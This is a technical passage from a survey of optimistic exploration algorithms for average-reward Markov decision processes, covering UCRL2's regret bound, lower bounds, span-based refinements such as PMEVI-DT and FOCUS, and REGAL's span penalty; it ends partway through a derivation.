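UCRL2 raises the expected next-state value as far as possible by adding half the radius to the probability of the best next state and taking the same amount from the worst. The resulting probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with an expected value of 7.5. UCRL2 moves only half the radius because the L1 distance includes both the 0.1 added and the 0.1 removed.

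If the worst state has less probability than the best state gains, UCRL2 takes the rest from the next worst. With a radius of 0.5, the best state gains 0.25. The worst state has only 0.2, so the other 0.05 comes from the middle state. The resulting distribution is (0.75, 0.25, 0), with an expected value of 8.75.

UCRL2's procedure comes from MBIE, and Strehl and Littman proved that no plausible transition law gives a higher expected value than the one it produces. Moving added probability from any other state to the best state raises the expected value or leaves it unchanged. The same is true of taking probability away from a less valuable state instead of a more valuable one. Neither change can improve the law that the procedure produces.

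The best next state may be one that has never followed the state-action pair, which affects how UCRL2 behaves in the MDP with the poor and rich states. Suppose again that the agent starts poor and knows the rewards but not where the actions lead, with $\delta=0.05$. Until it is rich, it loses 0.5 on each step if it stays and 0.6 if it moves. If $q$ is the upper limit on an action's chance of leading to the rich state, the agent optimistically expects to need $1/q$ attempts. It therefore compares a loss of $0.5/q_{\text{stay}}$ with a loss of $0.6/q_{\text{move}}$.

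At first both limits are 1, so UCRL2 makes the same mistake as R-MAX and stays. But the limit for staying falls as visits accumulate. After 64 visits it is 0.97, and staying still looks slightly better. After 128 visits it is 0.71, which raises the expected loss from staying to 0.70, and the agent begins to move. Including its attempts to cross, UCRL2 loses about 70 units of reward on average, compared with about 506 for R-MAX with a threshold of 1,000. R-MAX with a threshold of 100 would have lost about 56, but someone would have had to pick that threshold without knowing the crossing probability.

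### Why episodes end when a count doubles

MBIE updates its plan whenever it adds an observation to its model. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) describe the cost of solving the model again and again as an obstacle in large problems, and they propose faster versions of R-MAX and MBIE that update the plan incrementally, with little loss in the guarantees. UCRL2 solves its model in full but does so rarely. Each episode ends only when the agent has doubled its visits to some pair (or made its first visit), and a count can double only so many times. Over $T$ steps there are at most

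$$SA\log_2\frac{8T}{SA}$$

episodes. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at most 372 plans in a million steps.

Waiting costs little accuracy, because doubling a count narrows the interval by less than 30%.

Waiting to replan saves computation and also keeps the agent from changing its policy too often. A policy may need some time to reach the states where it earns its reward, and an agent that switches too often repeatedly loses reward on the way. Consider two states, where staying in either one gives a reward of 0.5 and crossing to the other gives nothing. Suppose the agent knows the transitions but not the rewards, and plans exactly after every step. Once it has stayed in one state more often than in the other, the other state has the wider reward interval and hence the higher upper limit. The agent crosses because any permanent gain outweighs a single step without reward when only the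 long-run average matters. After two more steps of staying, the comparison has reversed and it crosses back. It therefore crosses on every third step and forever loses an average of one sixth of a unit of reward per step compared with staying in either state, which is optimal. If it must instead wait for a count to double, its stays grow longer, and the number of crossings grows only with the logarithm of time.

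Auer and Ortner had warned that "switching policies too often may be harmful". UCRL computes a new policy when some confidence interval has shrunk to half its width, which takes about four times as many visits. The proof of UCRL2's regret bound likewise allows for a loss of up to the diameter $D$ in every episode, so the number of episodes must be small.

Doubling can also make the agent slow to react. In the example with the poor and rich states, an agent that planned exactly at every step would have started moving after 90 visits rather than 128, and saved 19 units of reward. The delays grow with the length of the run. If UCRL2 returns to a bad action after a million steps, the episode may last a very long time before any count doubles. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, measure this delay by the regret that follows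 an algorithm's switch from an optimal policy to a worse one. They prove that under the doubling rule this regret eventually grows in proportion to the time since the switch, in every recurrent MDP where exploration must continue forever. Most of the optimistic algorithms for average reward still use the rule or a variant.

Boone and Gaujal replace the doubling rule with one whose required percentage increase in visits shrinks over time, and leave extended value iteration unchanged. They prove that the regret after such a switch then grows only logarithmically in MDPs where every policy visits all states, and in communicating MDPs where the agent knows in advance which transitions are possible. The guarantee on total regret changes little.

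### Exploration bonuses instead of a whole model

An agent can be optimistic by adding a bonus to the reward instead of choosing a transition law. In the inner step above, the optimistic law raised the expected value from 6.5 to 7.5. Adding 1 to the reward and keeping the observed frequencies would have had the same effect. In general, the inner step raises the expected value by at most half the radius times the difference between the best and worst next-state values. The radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so a bonus that shrinks at the same rate can replace the inner step.

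Strehl and Littman's second algorithm, MBIE-EB, does this for discounted rewards. It computes the value $\tilde Q$ of each pair from

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ is a constant that the user sets. Without the last term, this is the usual equation for the optimal values in the estimated MDP, so any standard planning method can solve it. By Strehl and Littman's count, the saving in computation is only about a factor of $\log S$ per iteration, because MBIE has to sort the next states and MBIE-EB doesn't. They suspected that MBIE-EB would learn slightly more slowly in return. One possible reason is that a bonus ignores what the next states are worth. If they all have the same value, no change of law can raise the expected value and the inner step adds nothing,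 but MBIE-EB still adds the full bonus.

The size of the bonus must reflect how much the values of different states can differ. With discounted rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which the agent knows. With average reward there is no such limit to read off. Qian, Fruit and colleagues, in *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Discrete and Continuous Average Reward MDPs*, therefore assume that the agent knows an upper bound $c$ on the bias span. Their algorithm, SCAL+, gives each pair a bonus of

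$$(c+1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(20SAN/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{c}{N+1}$$

when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This bonus has no factor $S$ outside the logarithm. UCRL2 needs one because its confidence set must hold for every group of next states at once. A bonus only has to cover the error in a single number, the expected future reward computed with the true optimal values, which don't depend on the data. In the example with 10 states and 2 actions, at step one million, UCRL2's radius for a pair with 10,000 visits is 0.50. If next-state values differ by up to 6, the inner step can raise the expected value by as much as 1.5, while the bonus with $c=6$ is 0.30. Part of the gap comes from UCRL2's larger constants.

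Smaller bonuses should reduce needless exploration, and Qian and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which SCAL+ did better than algorithms with confidence sets. But they could not prove a better regret bound than that of SCAL, the confidence-set algorithm they started from. Their bound is weaker when $c$ is much too high, because it keeps growing with $c$, while SCAL's is limited by the diameter. This limit holds because, when the true MDP is in SCAL's confidence set, travel between states in SCAL's large MDP takes no longer than in the true one.

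## How much reward does UCRL2 lose, and could any algorithm lose less?

UCRL2's guarantee covers every MDP with a finite diameter $D$. Jaksch and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$$

for every number of steps $T>1$ and every starting state. The agent needs to know neither $D$ nor $T$. Because the bound grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$, the average loss per step tends to zero. Doubling the diameter or the number of states doubles the bound, while doubling the number of actions raises it by about 41%.

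The constant makes the bound weak for a long time. Take 10 states, 2 actions, $D=10$ and $\delta=0.1$. Regret can never exceed $T$, since rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the bound stays above $T$ for the first 520 million steps or so. It guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only after about 63 billion steps, or two years at a thousand steps per second. (For a problem of about the same size, R-MAX's theorem allowed for 40 years of exploration.)

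UCRL2 can lose far less reward than the bound allows. In the MDP with a poor and a rich state, it lost about 70 units of reward before it settled in the rich state, when it knew the rewards. The bound for that MDP exceeds $T$ for the first 18 million steps.

### From the optimistic model to the bound

The proof looks at one episode at a time. Let $\rho^*$ be the optimal average reward, and let $\tilde\rho$ be the average reward that the agent's chosen policy would earn in the optimistic model. Suppose that the episode begins at step $t$ and that the confidence set contains the true MDP. The agent chose the best model and policy in the set, up to an error of $1/\sqrt t$, so

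$$\tilde\rho\ \ge\ \rho^*-\frac{1}{\sqrt t}.$$

If the agent visits the pair $(s,a)$, whose true mean reward is $r(s,a)$, it therefore loses at most $\tilde\rho-r(s,a)$ on that step, plus the small error. This bound replaces the unknown optimum with the reward the agent expected to earn.

Extended value iteration supplies a formula for $\tilde\rho$. When it stops, one more iteration would raise the value $u(s)$ of every state by about $\tilde\rho$. With $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ for the optimistic reward and transition law of the pair, this means that

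$$\tilde\rho\ \approx\ \tilde r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s')\,u(s')-u(s).$$

Now subtract the true reward, and add and subtract the true law $p$:

$$\tilde\rho-r(s,a)\ \approx\ \big[\tilde r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big]+\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde p(s')-p(s')\big)u(s')+\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s')\,u(s')-u(s)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the error in the reward, which is at most twice the radius of the reward interval. The last bracket is the expected change in value over one step in the true MDP. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final state's value minus the first state's, plus random noise. The middle sum is the error in the transition law, and it contributes most of the bound.

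The proof limits it by using the fact that the values $u$ differ by at most $D$. The argument that the bias span cannot exceed the diameter also applies to $u$, because the true transition laws are among the plausible ones, so travel between states takes no longer when the agent can also choose the laws.

Adding a constant to every value leaves the middle sum unchanged, so we can take the values to lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. Both $\tilde p$ and $p$ lie within one radius of the observed frequencies, and hence within two radii of each other. After $N$ earlier visits to the pair, the middle sum is therefore at most

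$$2\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N}}\cdot\frac D2\ =\ D\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N}}.$$

It remains to add up $1/\sqrt N$ over all visits. If the agent updated the interval on every visit, the total for a pair with $n$ visits would be at most

$$1+\frac1{\sqrt2}+\dots+\frac1{\sqrt n}\ \le\ 2\sqrt n.$$

UCRL2 keeps the same interval for a whole episode, but no count can more than double in that time, so the factor rises only from 2 to $\sqrt2+1$. The sum of $\sqrt n$ over all pairs is largest when the agent visits every pair $T/(SA)$ times, and then it equals $\sqrt{SAT}$. Errors in the transition laws therefore cost at most

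$$(\sqrt2+1)\,D\sqrt{14\,S\log(2AT/\delta)}\,\sqrt{SAT}\ \approx\ 9\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(2AT/\delta)}.$$

The other losses are smaller. The loss from errors in the rewards lacks the factor $D$ and the second $\sqrt S$. The random noise in the last bracket adds a term of order $D\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor, and each change of policy adds at most $D$.

The confidence set can also miss the true MDP. An episode that begins at step $t$ lasts at most about $t$ steps, so even if every confidence set failed up to step $T^{1/4}$, the loss would be at most about $\sqrt T$. Later failures are very unlikely, because their probability shrinks as $1/t^6$. Jaksch and colleagues absorb all these terms, and the differences between the logarithms, into the main term, which gives the constant 34.

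The bound contains a factor of $S$ because $\sqrt S$ enters twice, once from the number of state-action pairs the agent has to learn about and once from the L1 radius.

The second factor would be unnecessary if the values $u$ did not depend on the agent's data. The error in the expected next-state value would then be of order $D/\sqrt N$, and the regret of order $D\sqrt{SAT}$. But UCRL2 computes $u$ from the same data as $\hat p$, so their errors may be related. Much of the later work on tabular MDPs is about removing the second factor despite this dependence.

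Jaksch and colleagues also apply the theorem to an environment that changes $\ell-1$ times. If the agent knows $\ell$, it can restart UCRL2 on a fixed schedule and discard the old data. Frequent restarts limit the time it spends using data from before a change, but they also make it relearn the environment more often. Their schedule gives regret of order $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt A$, up to a logarithmic factor, if the diameter never exceeds $D$.

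### A lower bound for every algorithm

Jaksch and colleagues also state a limit on what any learner can achieve. Suppose that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D\ge20\log_AS$ and $T\ge DSA$. Then for every algorithm there is an MDP of this size and diameter in which its expected regret is at least

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

The condition on $D$ excludes only well-connected MDPs. No MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions can have a diameter below $\log_AS-3$, because an agent with few actions cannot reach many states quickly.

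The proof uses an MDP in which one action is slightly better than many otherwise equal ones. This MDP is built from $S/2$ copies of a two-state MDP, in which the bad state gives no reward and the good state gives 1. In the two-state MDP, every action moves the agent to the other state with probability $q=4/D$. In the full MDP, about half of the actions can take the agent to the good state, and the others move it between copies along a tree. In one bad state, one action reaches the good state with probability $q+\varepsilon$ instead of $q$.

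The agent has about $SA/4$ candidates for the better action. Distinguishing $q+\varepsilon$ from $q$ takes on the order of $q/\varepsilon^2$ attempts per candidate, so finding the better action takes on the order of $SAq/\varepsilon^2$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{SA/(DT)}$, the agent cannot find it within $T$ steps.

Without the better action, the agent spends half of its time in good states and earns 0.5 per step, about $\varepsilon D/16$ less than it would earn with that action. Over $T$ steps the loss is therefore of order $\varepsilon DT$, which is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. The argument works because the MDP is tabular, so trying one candidate gives the agent no information about the others.

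The proof establishes the rate but not the constant. Its last line gives $0.015\sqrt{D'kA'T}$, where $D'$ is the diameter of a single copy, $k$ is the number of copies and $A'$ is the number of candidate actions in each. These three quantities are at most $D/4$, $S/2$ and $A/2$, so the proved bound is at most about $0.004\sqrt{DSAT}$.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) later obtained larger constants in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They arrange two-state blocks in a binary tree, so that moving between blocks takes only three actions per state and the rest can be candidates. Their lower bound is $0.0200\sqrt{DSAT}$ when the number of states is even and at least 40, there are at least 10 actions, and the diameter $D$ and $T$ are large enough. With 40 states, $D$ must be at least 64. Under stricter conditions, including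 at least 100 states and 100 actions, the constant is 0.0291. The bounds apply to the class of MDPs with diameter at most $D$.

Setting $\delta=1/T$ turns UCRL2's guarantee into a bound on expected regret, because a failure of the guarantee then adds at most 1 on average. For 40 states, 10 actions and $D=64$ over $10^{14}$ steps, this upper bound is about $2.2\times10^{13}$ and the lower bound is about $3.2\times10^7$, a ratio of about 690,000. Constants account for a factor of 1,700, the different dependence on $D$ and $S$ for a factor of 51, and the logarithm for a factor of 8. Most later research has tried to reduce the factor of 51, which is $\sqrt{DS}$ and grows with the size of the problem.

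### Removing the extra factors

Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound had the right powers of $S$ and $D$, and that better algorithms or proofs would lower the upper bound to match it.

The extra $\sqrt D$ comes from treating every transition as if it could change the agent's prospects by $D$. In the example with a poor and a rich state, the bias span is 6 and an attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.1, so the variance of the next state's value is $0.1\times0.9\times6^2=3.24$. If the probability of crossing were 0.01, the span would be 60 and the variance about 36. The span would grow tenfold and the variance about elevenfold. But Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, and the largest variance possible for that range would grow a hundredfold, from 9 to 900.

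More generally, the expected change in value on any step under the optimal policy is at most 1, because it equals the average reward minus the immediate reward. A large jump in value must therefore be rare or follow a long wait. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, prove that their version of this variance totals order $cT$ over $T$ steps, where $c$ is the bias span, ignoring logarithms and a term that does not grow with $T$. Assuming the worst case at every step would give $c^2T$.

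Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of this, because its intervals depend on the observed variance. For values $u$ that are fixed in advance and have range $c$, the error in the expected next-state value is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(3T/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{3c\log(3T/\delta)}{N},$$

where $V$ is the variance of $u$ under the observed frequencies. The second term shrinks as $1/N$ and soon matters little. UCRL2B, by Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, uses intervals of this type and has a regret bound of order $S\sqrt{DAT}$, ignoring logarithms. That removes the extra $\sqrt D$ but leaves the extra $\sqrt S$.

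An earlier algorithm, KL-UCRL, measures the distance between transition laws by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how quickly data from one law would rule out the other. Accounts of its regret bound differ. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, list it as $S\sqrt{DAT}$, while Zamir and colleagues say it is no better than UCRL2's $DS\sqrt{AT}$ in the worst case. The bound they cite sums the variances of all state-action pairs, regardless of how often the agent visits them. Each variance can be of order $D^2$, which supports their account.

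Zhang and Ji removed the extra $\sqrt S$ in 2019 with an algorithm called EBF, whose regret is of order $\sqrt{cSAT}$. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, because in the hard example of Jaksch and colleagues, a good state is worth about $D/8$ more than the bad state next to it, so the span is of the same order as the diameter. But EBF requires an upper bound on the span as input, and it has to solve optimization problems for which no efficient method is known.

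### The first practical algorithm with the optimal rate

Boone and Zhang's algorithm, PMEVI-DT, reaches the same rate without knowing the span. With UCRL2's confidence sets, it takes on the order of $DS^3AT$ operations. It keeps UCRL2's episodes but changes extended value iteration.

PMEVI-DT first estimates how much the states differ in value under optimal play. In the two-state example, an agent going from poor to rich earns 6 units of reward less than the long-run average would give it, which equals the difference in value between the two states. PMEVI-DT measures this shortfall whenever the agent travels between two states. A suboptimal route would make the shortfall larger than the difference in value, so the margin of error depends on an estimate of the regret so far.

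These estimates give the agent a set of plausible values for the states. After each iteration, the algorithm lowers any value that is too far above the others to belong to this set. It also limits the optimistic choice of transition law so that the expected next-state value exceeds the expectation under the observed frequencies by at most a Bernstein-type margin.

To see how this avoids the extra $\sqrt S$, write $h^*$ for the true optimal values and $h$ for the values the algorithm computes. The error in the transition law splits into

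$$(\tilde p-p)\,h\ =\ (\hat p-p)\,h^*+(\tilde p-\hat p)\,h+(\hat p-p)(h-h^*),$$

where each product stands for a sum over next states. In the first term $h^*$ does not depend on the data, so Bernstein's inequality applies without a factor of $S$. The new margin limits the second term. The third still has to allow for errors in every direction, but it is multiplied by $h-h^*$, which becomes small as the agent learns the values.

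The improvement may take a very long time to appear, because Boone and Zhang's full bound has a second term of order $cS^{5/2}A^{3/2}T^{9/20}$. The exponent of $T$ is only slightly below one half, so this term stays larger than the first until $T$ reaches about $c^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$, as Zamir and colleagues point out. With 10 states, 2 actions and a span of 10, that is about $10^{56}$ steps.

Boone and Zhang's experiments show no early benefit either. They tested several algorithms on RiverSwim, a small chain of states that is hard to learn because its diameter and span are large. On a version with five states, replacing extended value iteration with their procedure made almost no difference. Most of the regret arose early, when the agent had too little data to estimate how the states differed in value. In a three-state version, they told the agent in advance that each state was worth at least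 a certain amount more than the one before it. This considerably shortened the early phase of high regret.

### How soon can the optimal rate begin?

Zamir and colleagues reduced the waiting time with an algorithm called FOCUS, which adds exploration bonuses instead of choosing an optimistic model. It assumes that the rewards and $T$ are known, and it discounts future rewards by a factor of $1-1/T$, which is so close to 1 that the discounting has almost no effect. At the start of each episode, it computes the value of every state-action pair from the observed frequencies plus a Bernstein-type bonus, repeating the calculation until the values converge. It also caps each state's value at $H$ above the lowest state's value.

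If the agent knows the span $c$, it can set $H=2c$, and its regret is then of order $\sqrt{cSAT}+cS^2A$, ignoring logarithms. In a deterministic MDP, the first term disappears and the regret hardly grows with $T$.

An agent that doesn't know the span can set $H=\sqrt{T/(S^3A)}$. The bonuses then add regret of order $HS^2A=\sqrt{SAT}$, which does not change the rate. But the guarantee applies only once $H$ is large enough for the true span, which takes on the order of $c^2S^3A$ steps.

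The following table compares the bounds. All entries omit constants and logarithms, and the last column is for 10 states, 2 actions and a span of 10.

| Algorithm | Main term of the regret bound | Efficient to compute | Must know the span | Steps before the optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | yes | no | not proved |
| UCRL2B | $S\sqrt{DAT}$ | yes | no | not proved |
| EBF | $\sqrt{cSAT}$ | no | yes | $8\times10^{15}$ |
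| PMEVI-DT | $\sqrt{cSAT}$ | yes | no | $10^{56}$ |
| FOCUS | $\sqrt{cSAT}$ | yes | no | 200,000 |
| FOCUS with known span | $\sqrt{cSAT}$ | yes | yes | 20,000 |

With $T=200{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, the constants in FOCUS's bonus push it above 1, the largest possible reward, for every pair with fewer than about 7,000 visits. Visiting all 20 pairs that often would take 140,000 steps, most of the run. The true waiting time is therefore probably well above 200,000 steps, but far below $10^{56}$.

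Zamir and colleagues also prove that an agent's regret can be higher when it doesn't know the span. If it knows the span, the part of the regret that does not grow with $T$ can be proportional to $c$. If it doesn't know the span, no algorithm can make that part smaller than order $c^2SA$ in general. The proof uses two MDPs with very different spans and shows that no single algorithm can do well enough in both.

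### When regret grows only logarithmically

The bounds so far allow for the worst MDP of a given size, and the hard example becomes harder as $T$ grows because the advantage of the better action shrinks. In any one MDP the differences between policies are fixed, so the agent's regret can eventually grow much more slowly than $\sqrt T$.

Jaksch and colleagues define the gap $g$ as the difference between the optimal average reward and the next highest average reward that any policy earns from any starting state. In the two-state example, the optimum is 1 and an agent that stays poor earns 0.5, so $g=0.5$. They prove that UCRL2's expected regret is at most of order

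$$\frac{D^2S^2A\log T}{g},$$

plus a term that depends on the MDP but not on $T$.

The proof counts the steps in episodes with an average loss above some $\varepsilon$. If there are $L$ such steps, the regret on them is at least $\varepsilon L$. By the same argument as for the main theorem, it is also at most $34DS\sqrt{LA\log(T/\delta)}$. Both can be true only if

$$L\ \le\ \frac{34^2D^2S^2A\log(T/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

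With $\varepsilon=g/2$, any policy that isn't optimal has an expected average loss of at least $\varepsilon$ in a long enough episode, so the agent can spend only a logarithmic number of steps in long episodes that follow such a policy. The additional term covers episodes too short for a policy's long-run average to show. The logarithmic bound improves on the $\sqrt T$ bound only after on the order of $D^2S^2A/g^2$ steps, ignoring logarithms, which is a large number when $g$ is small.

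In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Boone and Maillard (2025) determined how small the logarithmic term can be. They consider consistent algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ in every MDP of a given class. Without a condition like this, an algorithm could do perfectly in one MDP by always following that MDP's best policy, and fail in all the others.

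One example is an MDP with two circles of five states each. The inner circle gives an average reward of 2 per step and the outer circle 1, with random noise. A second MDP differs only in that its outer circle gives 2.1. An agent that stays on the inner circle can't tell which MDP it is in, so it has to keep returning to the outer circle, even in the first MDP, where it loses an average of 1 unit of reward for each step it spends there.

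How often the agent must return depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the first MDP and the second at the state-action pairs it visits. If this divergence, summed over all visits, is only $a\log T$ with $a<1$, then an agent in the second MDP has a probability of roughly $T^{-a}$ of seeing data typical of the first. Given such data, it would stay on the wrong circle for most of the run and lose reward of order $T$. Its expected regret would then be of order $T^{1-a}$, which is too much for a consistent algorithm.

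Boone and Maillard call a model confusing if it agrees with the true MDP $M$ on every pair that some optimal policy visits forever, but has no optimal policy in common with $M$. The agent must collect enough data to reject every confusing model, and should do so as cheaply as possible. The regret of a consistent algorithm is at least about $K(M)\log T$ for large $T$, where

$$K(M)=\min_\mu\sum_z\mu(z)\,\Delta(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_z\mu(z)\,\mathrm{KL}_z(M\|M')\ge1\ \text{ for every confusing }M'.$$

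The index $z$ runs over the state-action pairs, $\mathrm{KL}_z$ is the divergence at pair $z$, and $\Delta(z)$ is the long-run loss from using the pair once. The number $\mu(z)$ is how often the agent visits the pair, in units of $\log T$. The visits must also be possible in the MDP, so the agent has to enter each state as often as it leaves it. It may therefore have to go around the whole outer circle to test one of the rewards there, whereas in a bandit it can try any arm at any time.

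In the MDP with a poor and a rich state, $K(M)$ is zero. Staying rich already gives the highest possible reward, and moving is known to work sometimes, so no confusing model exists. In other MDPs, confusing models can make $K(M)$ hard to compute. Boone and Maillard prove that computing it is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard in general, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete.

Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, showed that the bound can nevertheless be reached. Boone's algorithm estimates $K(M)$ from the data and uses the solution of the minimization problem to plan its exploration. The estimate needs care because $K(M)$ can jump when the transition probabilities change slightly. In every communicating MDP, the algorithm's regret is $K(M)\log T$ plus a term that grows more slowly than $\log T$. The result gives no explicit limit on that second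 term, so it does not determine how many steps the agent needs before its regret comes close to $K(M)\log T$.

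## What did REGAL change, and which of its claims have held?

UCRL2's regret bound gives no guarantee when the diameter is infinite, and a single state that the agent cannot revisit makes the diameter infinite. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of a standard taxi simulation. Each state combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 states can never occur.

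A small MDP shows what goes wrong. The agent begins in a *start* state, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to *home*. At home, *stay* gives 0.5, *search* gives 0.4, and both lead back home. The best policy always stays, so the optimal average reward and the bias span are both 0.5. Suppose the agent knows the rewards but not where the actions lead. It has seen the start state only once, so its data are consistent with a model in which it could remain there and receive 1 at every step. The data are also always consistent with some small chance that an action taken at home leads back to the start.

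UCRL2's optimistic model therefore always has an average reward of 1, and the agent keeps looking for the way back that loses the least reward. Each action's upper limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so if the agent plans exactly, it prefers searching whenever the number of times it has searched is less than $(0.5/0.6)^2$, or 69%, of the number of times it has stayed. The doubling rule can let that ratio fall to 35% before the agent replans. After a short initial phase, searches always make up at least a quarter of the agent's steps, so it loses at least 25,000 units of reward per million steps.

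### Penalizing the bias span

Bartlett and Tewari kept UCRL2's episodes and, apart from a constant, its intervals for transition probabilities. They changed the rule for choosing a model. Write $\rho(M)$ for the optimal average reward in model $M$ and $\mathrm{sp}(M)$ for its bias span. REGAL picks the plausible model with the highest value of

$$\rho(M)-C\,\mathrm{sp}(M),$$

where $C$ sets the strength of the penalty, and follows the best policy for that model.

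Suppose that in the example the data allow at most a 1% chance of getting back to the start. In UCRL2's optimistic model, the agent would wait 100 steps on average and lose 0.5 on each, so the span is 50. With $C=0.02$, that model scores $1-1=0$, whereas the true model scores $0.5-0.01=0.49$, so REGAL rejects the optimistic model. If a model's high reward depends on an unlikely transition, the span includes the reward lost while waiting for it, so the penalty is largest for models that rely on the least likely transitions.

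### Why the span is at most the one-way diameter

Bartlett and Tewari also defined the one-way diameter, $D_{\text{ow}}$. It is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to reach the best state (the one with the highest value under optimal play) from the starting state where this takes longest. Unlike the diameter, it does not depend on the time needed to reach other states.

Their example has two states. State 1 gives a reward of $1-\alpha$ per step and state 2 gives 1. In state 1, one action stays there and the other moves to state 2 with probability $\varepsilon$. The agent cannot leave state 2, so the diameter is infinite. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, reaching state 2 takes 100 steps on average, and each of those steps gives 0.1 less reward than a step in state 2, so the one-way diameter is 100 and the span is 10.

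As written, the example is not weakly communicating, because an agent that always takes the first action never leaves state 1. Giving that action a crossing probability of 0.005 fixes this without changing any of the three numbers.

The argument that the span cannot exceed the diameter carries over to the one-way diameter. Its exact form is an inequality that holds for any two states and any policy:

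$$h^*(s_2)-h^*(s_1)\ \le\ \rho^*\,T_{s_1\to s_2}.$$

Here $h^*$ stands for the states' values under optimal play, $\rho^*$ for the optimal average reward, and $T_{s_1\to s_2}$ for the expected number of steps the policy takes from $s_1$ to $s_2$. To prove it, let $V_n(s)$ be the most reward the agent can expect in $n$ steps from $s$. An agent in $s_1$ can travel to $s_2$, which takes a random number of steps $\tau$, and then act optimally for the remaining $n-\tau$ steps. Even if it earns nothing on the way, this gives

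$$V_n(s_1)\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[V_{n-\tau}(s_2)\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_n(s_2)-V_n(s_1)\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[V_n(s_2)-V_{n-\tau}(s_2)\big].$$

As $n$ grows, the left side of the second inequality approaches $h^*(s_2)-h^*(s_1)$. The right side is the value of having $\tau$ extra steps, each worth $\rho^*$ in the long run. (If the MDP moves in fixed cycles, these limits may not exist. Bartlett and Tewari then add a chance of standing still at every step and rescale the rewards, which leaves $h^*$ unchanged.)

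Now let $s_1$ be the worst state and $s_2$ the best, and choose the policy that gets from $s_1$ to $s_2$ fastest. The span is then at most $\rho^*D_{\text{ow}}$, which is at most $D_{\text{ow}}$ because rewards do not exceed 1. The diameter is a maximum over all destinations, so it is at least $D_{\text{ow}}$.

### Three versions of the algorithm

REGAL's proof follows UCRL2's up to the point where errors in the transition laws are multiplied by the range of the optimistic values. UCRL2 limits that range by $D$. REGAL instead uses the fact that its chosen model scores at least as high as the true one. Let an episode last $n$ steps, let $\mathrm{sp}_k$ be the span of the chosen model and $\mathrm{sp}^*$ the true span, and let $W$ be the total width of the transition intervals over the episode's visits, plus an allowance for noise. Apart from smaller terms, the regret in the episode is at most

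$$W\,\mathrm{sp}_k-Cn\,(\mathrm{sp}_k-\mathrm{sp}^*).$$

If $C=W/n$, the terms with $\mathrm{sp}_k$ cancel and $W\,\mathrm{sp}^*$ remains. Adding this up over all episodes gives a regret of order $\mathrm{sp}^*S\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithms.

But $W/n$ depends on how often the agent will visit each state-action pair during the episode, and the agent has to set $C$ before the episode begins. The visits depend on chance, the unknown MDP, and the policy, which in turn depends on $C$. Bartlett and Tewari acknowledged that nobody could run REGAL with these choices, and proposed two alternatives.

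| Version | How it picks a model | What it must know | Claimed regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL | highest $\rho(M)-C\,\mathrm{sp}(M)$ | future visit counts | $\mathrm{sp}^*S\sqrt{AT}$ |
| REGAL.C | highest $\rho(M)$ with $\mathrm{sp}(M)\le H$ | a bound $H\ge\mathrm{sp}^*$ | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ |
| REGAL.D | as REGAL, with $C$ based on a guessed episode length | neither | $\mathrm{sp}^*S\sqrt{SAT}$ |

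REGAL.C replaces the penalty with a hard limit, $H$. In the start-and-home example with $H=1$, getting back to the start can be worth at most 1 in any model that REGAL.C considers. Searching gives 0.1 less reward than staying, so it can look better only while the upper confidence bound on its chance of getting back is above 0.1. At step one million, with $\delta=0.05$, about 11,000 searches are enough to bring the bound below 0.1. The number of searches needed grows logarithmically with time, whereas the number UCRL2 makes grows linearly.

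All three guarantees assume that the agent knows the rewards. Bartlett and Tewari wrote that estimating the rewards would raise the bound only by a constant factor, but this fails when the span is close to zero. A bandit has one state, so its span is zero and the bound would be zero too, but every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{AT}$. Shihab and colleagues avoid the problem by treating any span below 1 as 1.

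### The sign error in REGAL.D

REGAL.D divides each episode into pieces with guessed lengths $\ell=2,4,8,\dots$ and uses $C=b/\sqrt\ell$ in each, where $b$ is roughly $2S\sqrt{12\log(2AT/\delta)}$. If a piece actually lasts $n$ steps, the proof has to show that the chosen model's span drops out, which requires

$$\mathrm{sp}_k\Big(b\sqrt n-\frac{b}{\sqrt\ell}\,n\Big)\ \le\ 0.$$

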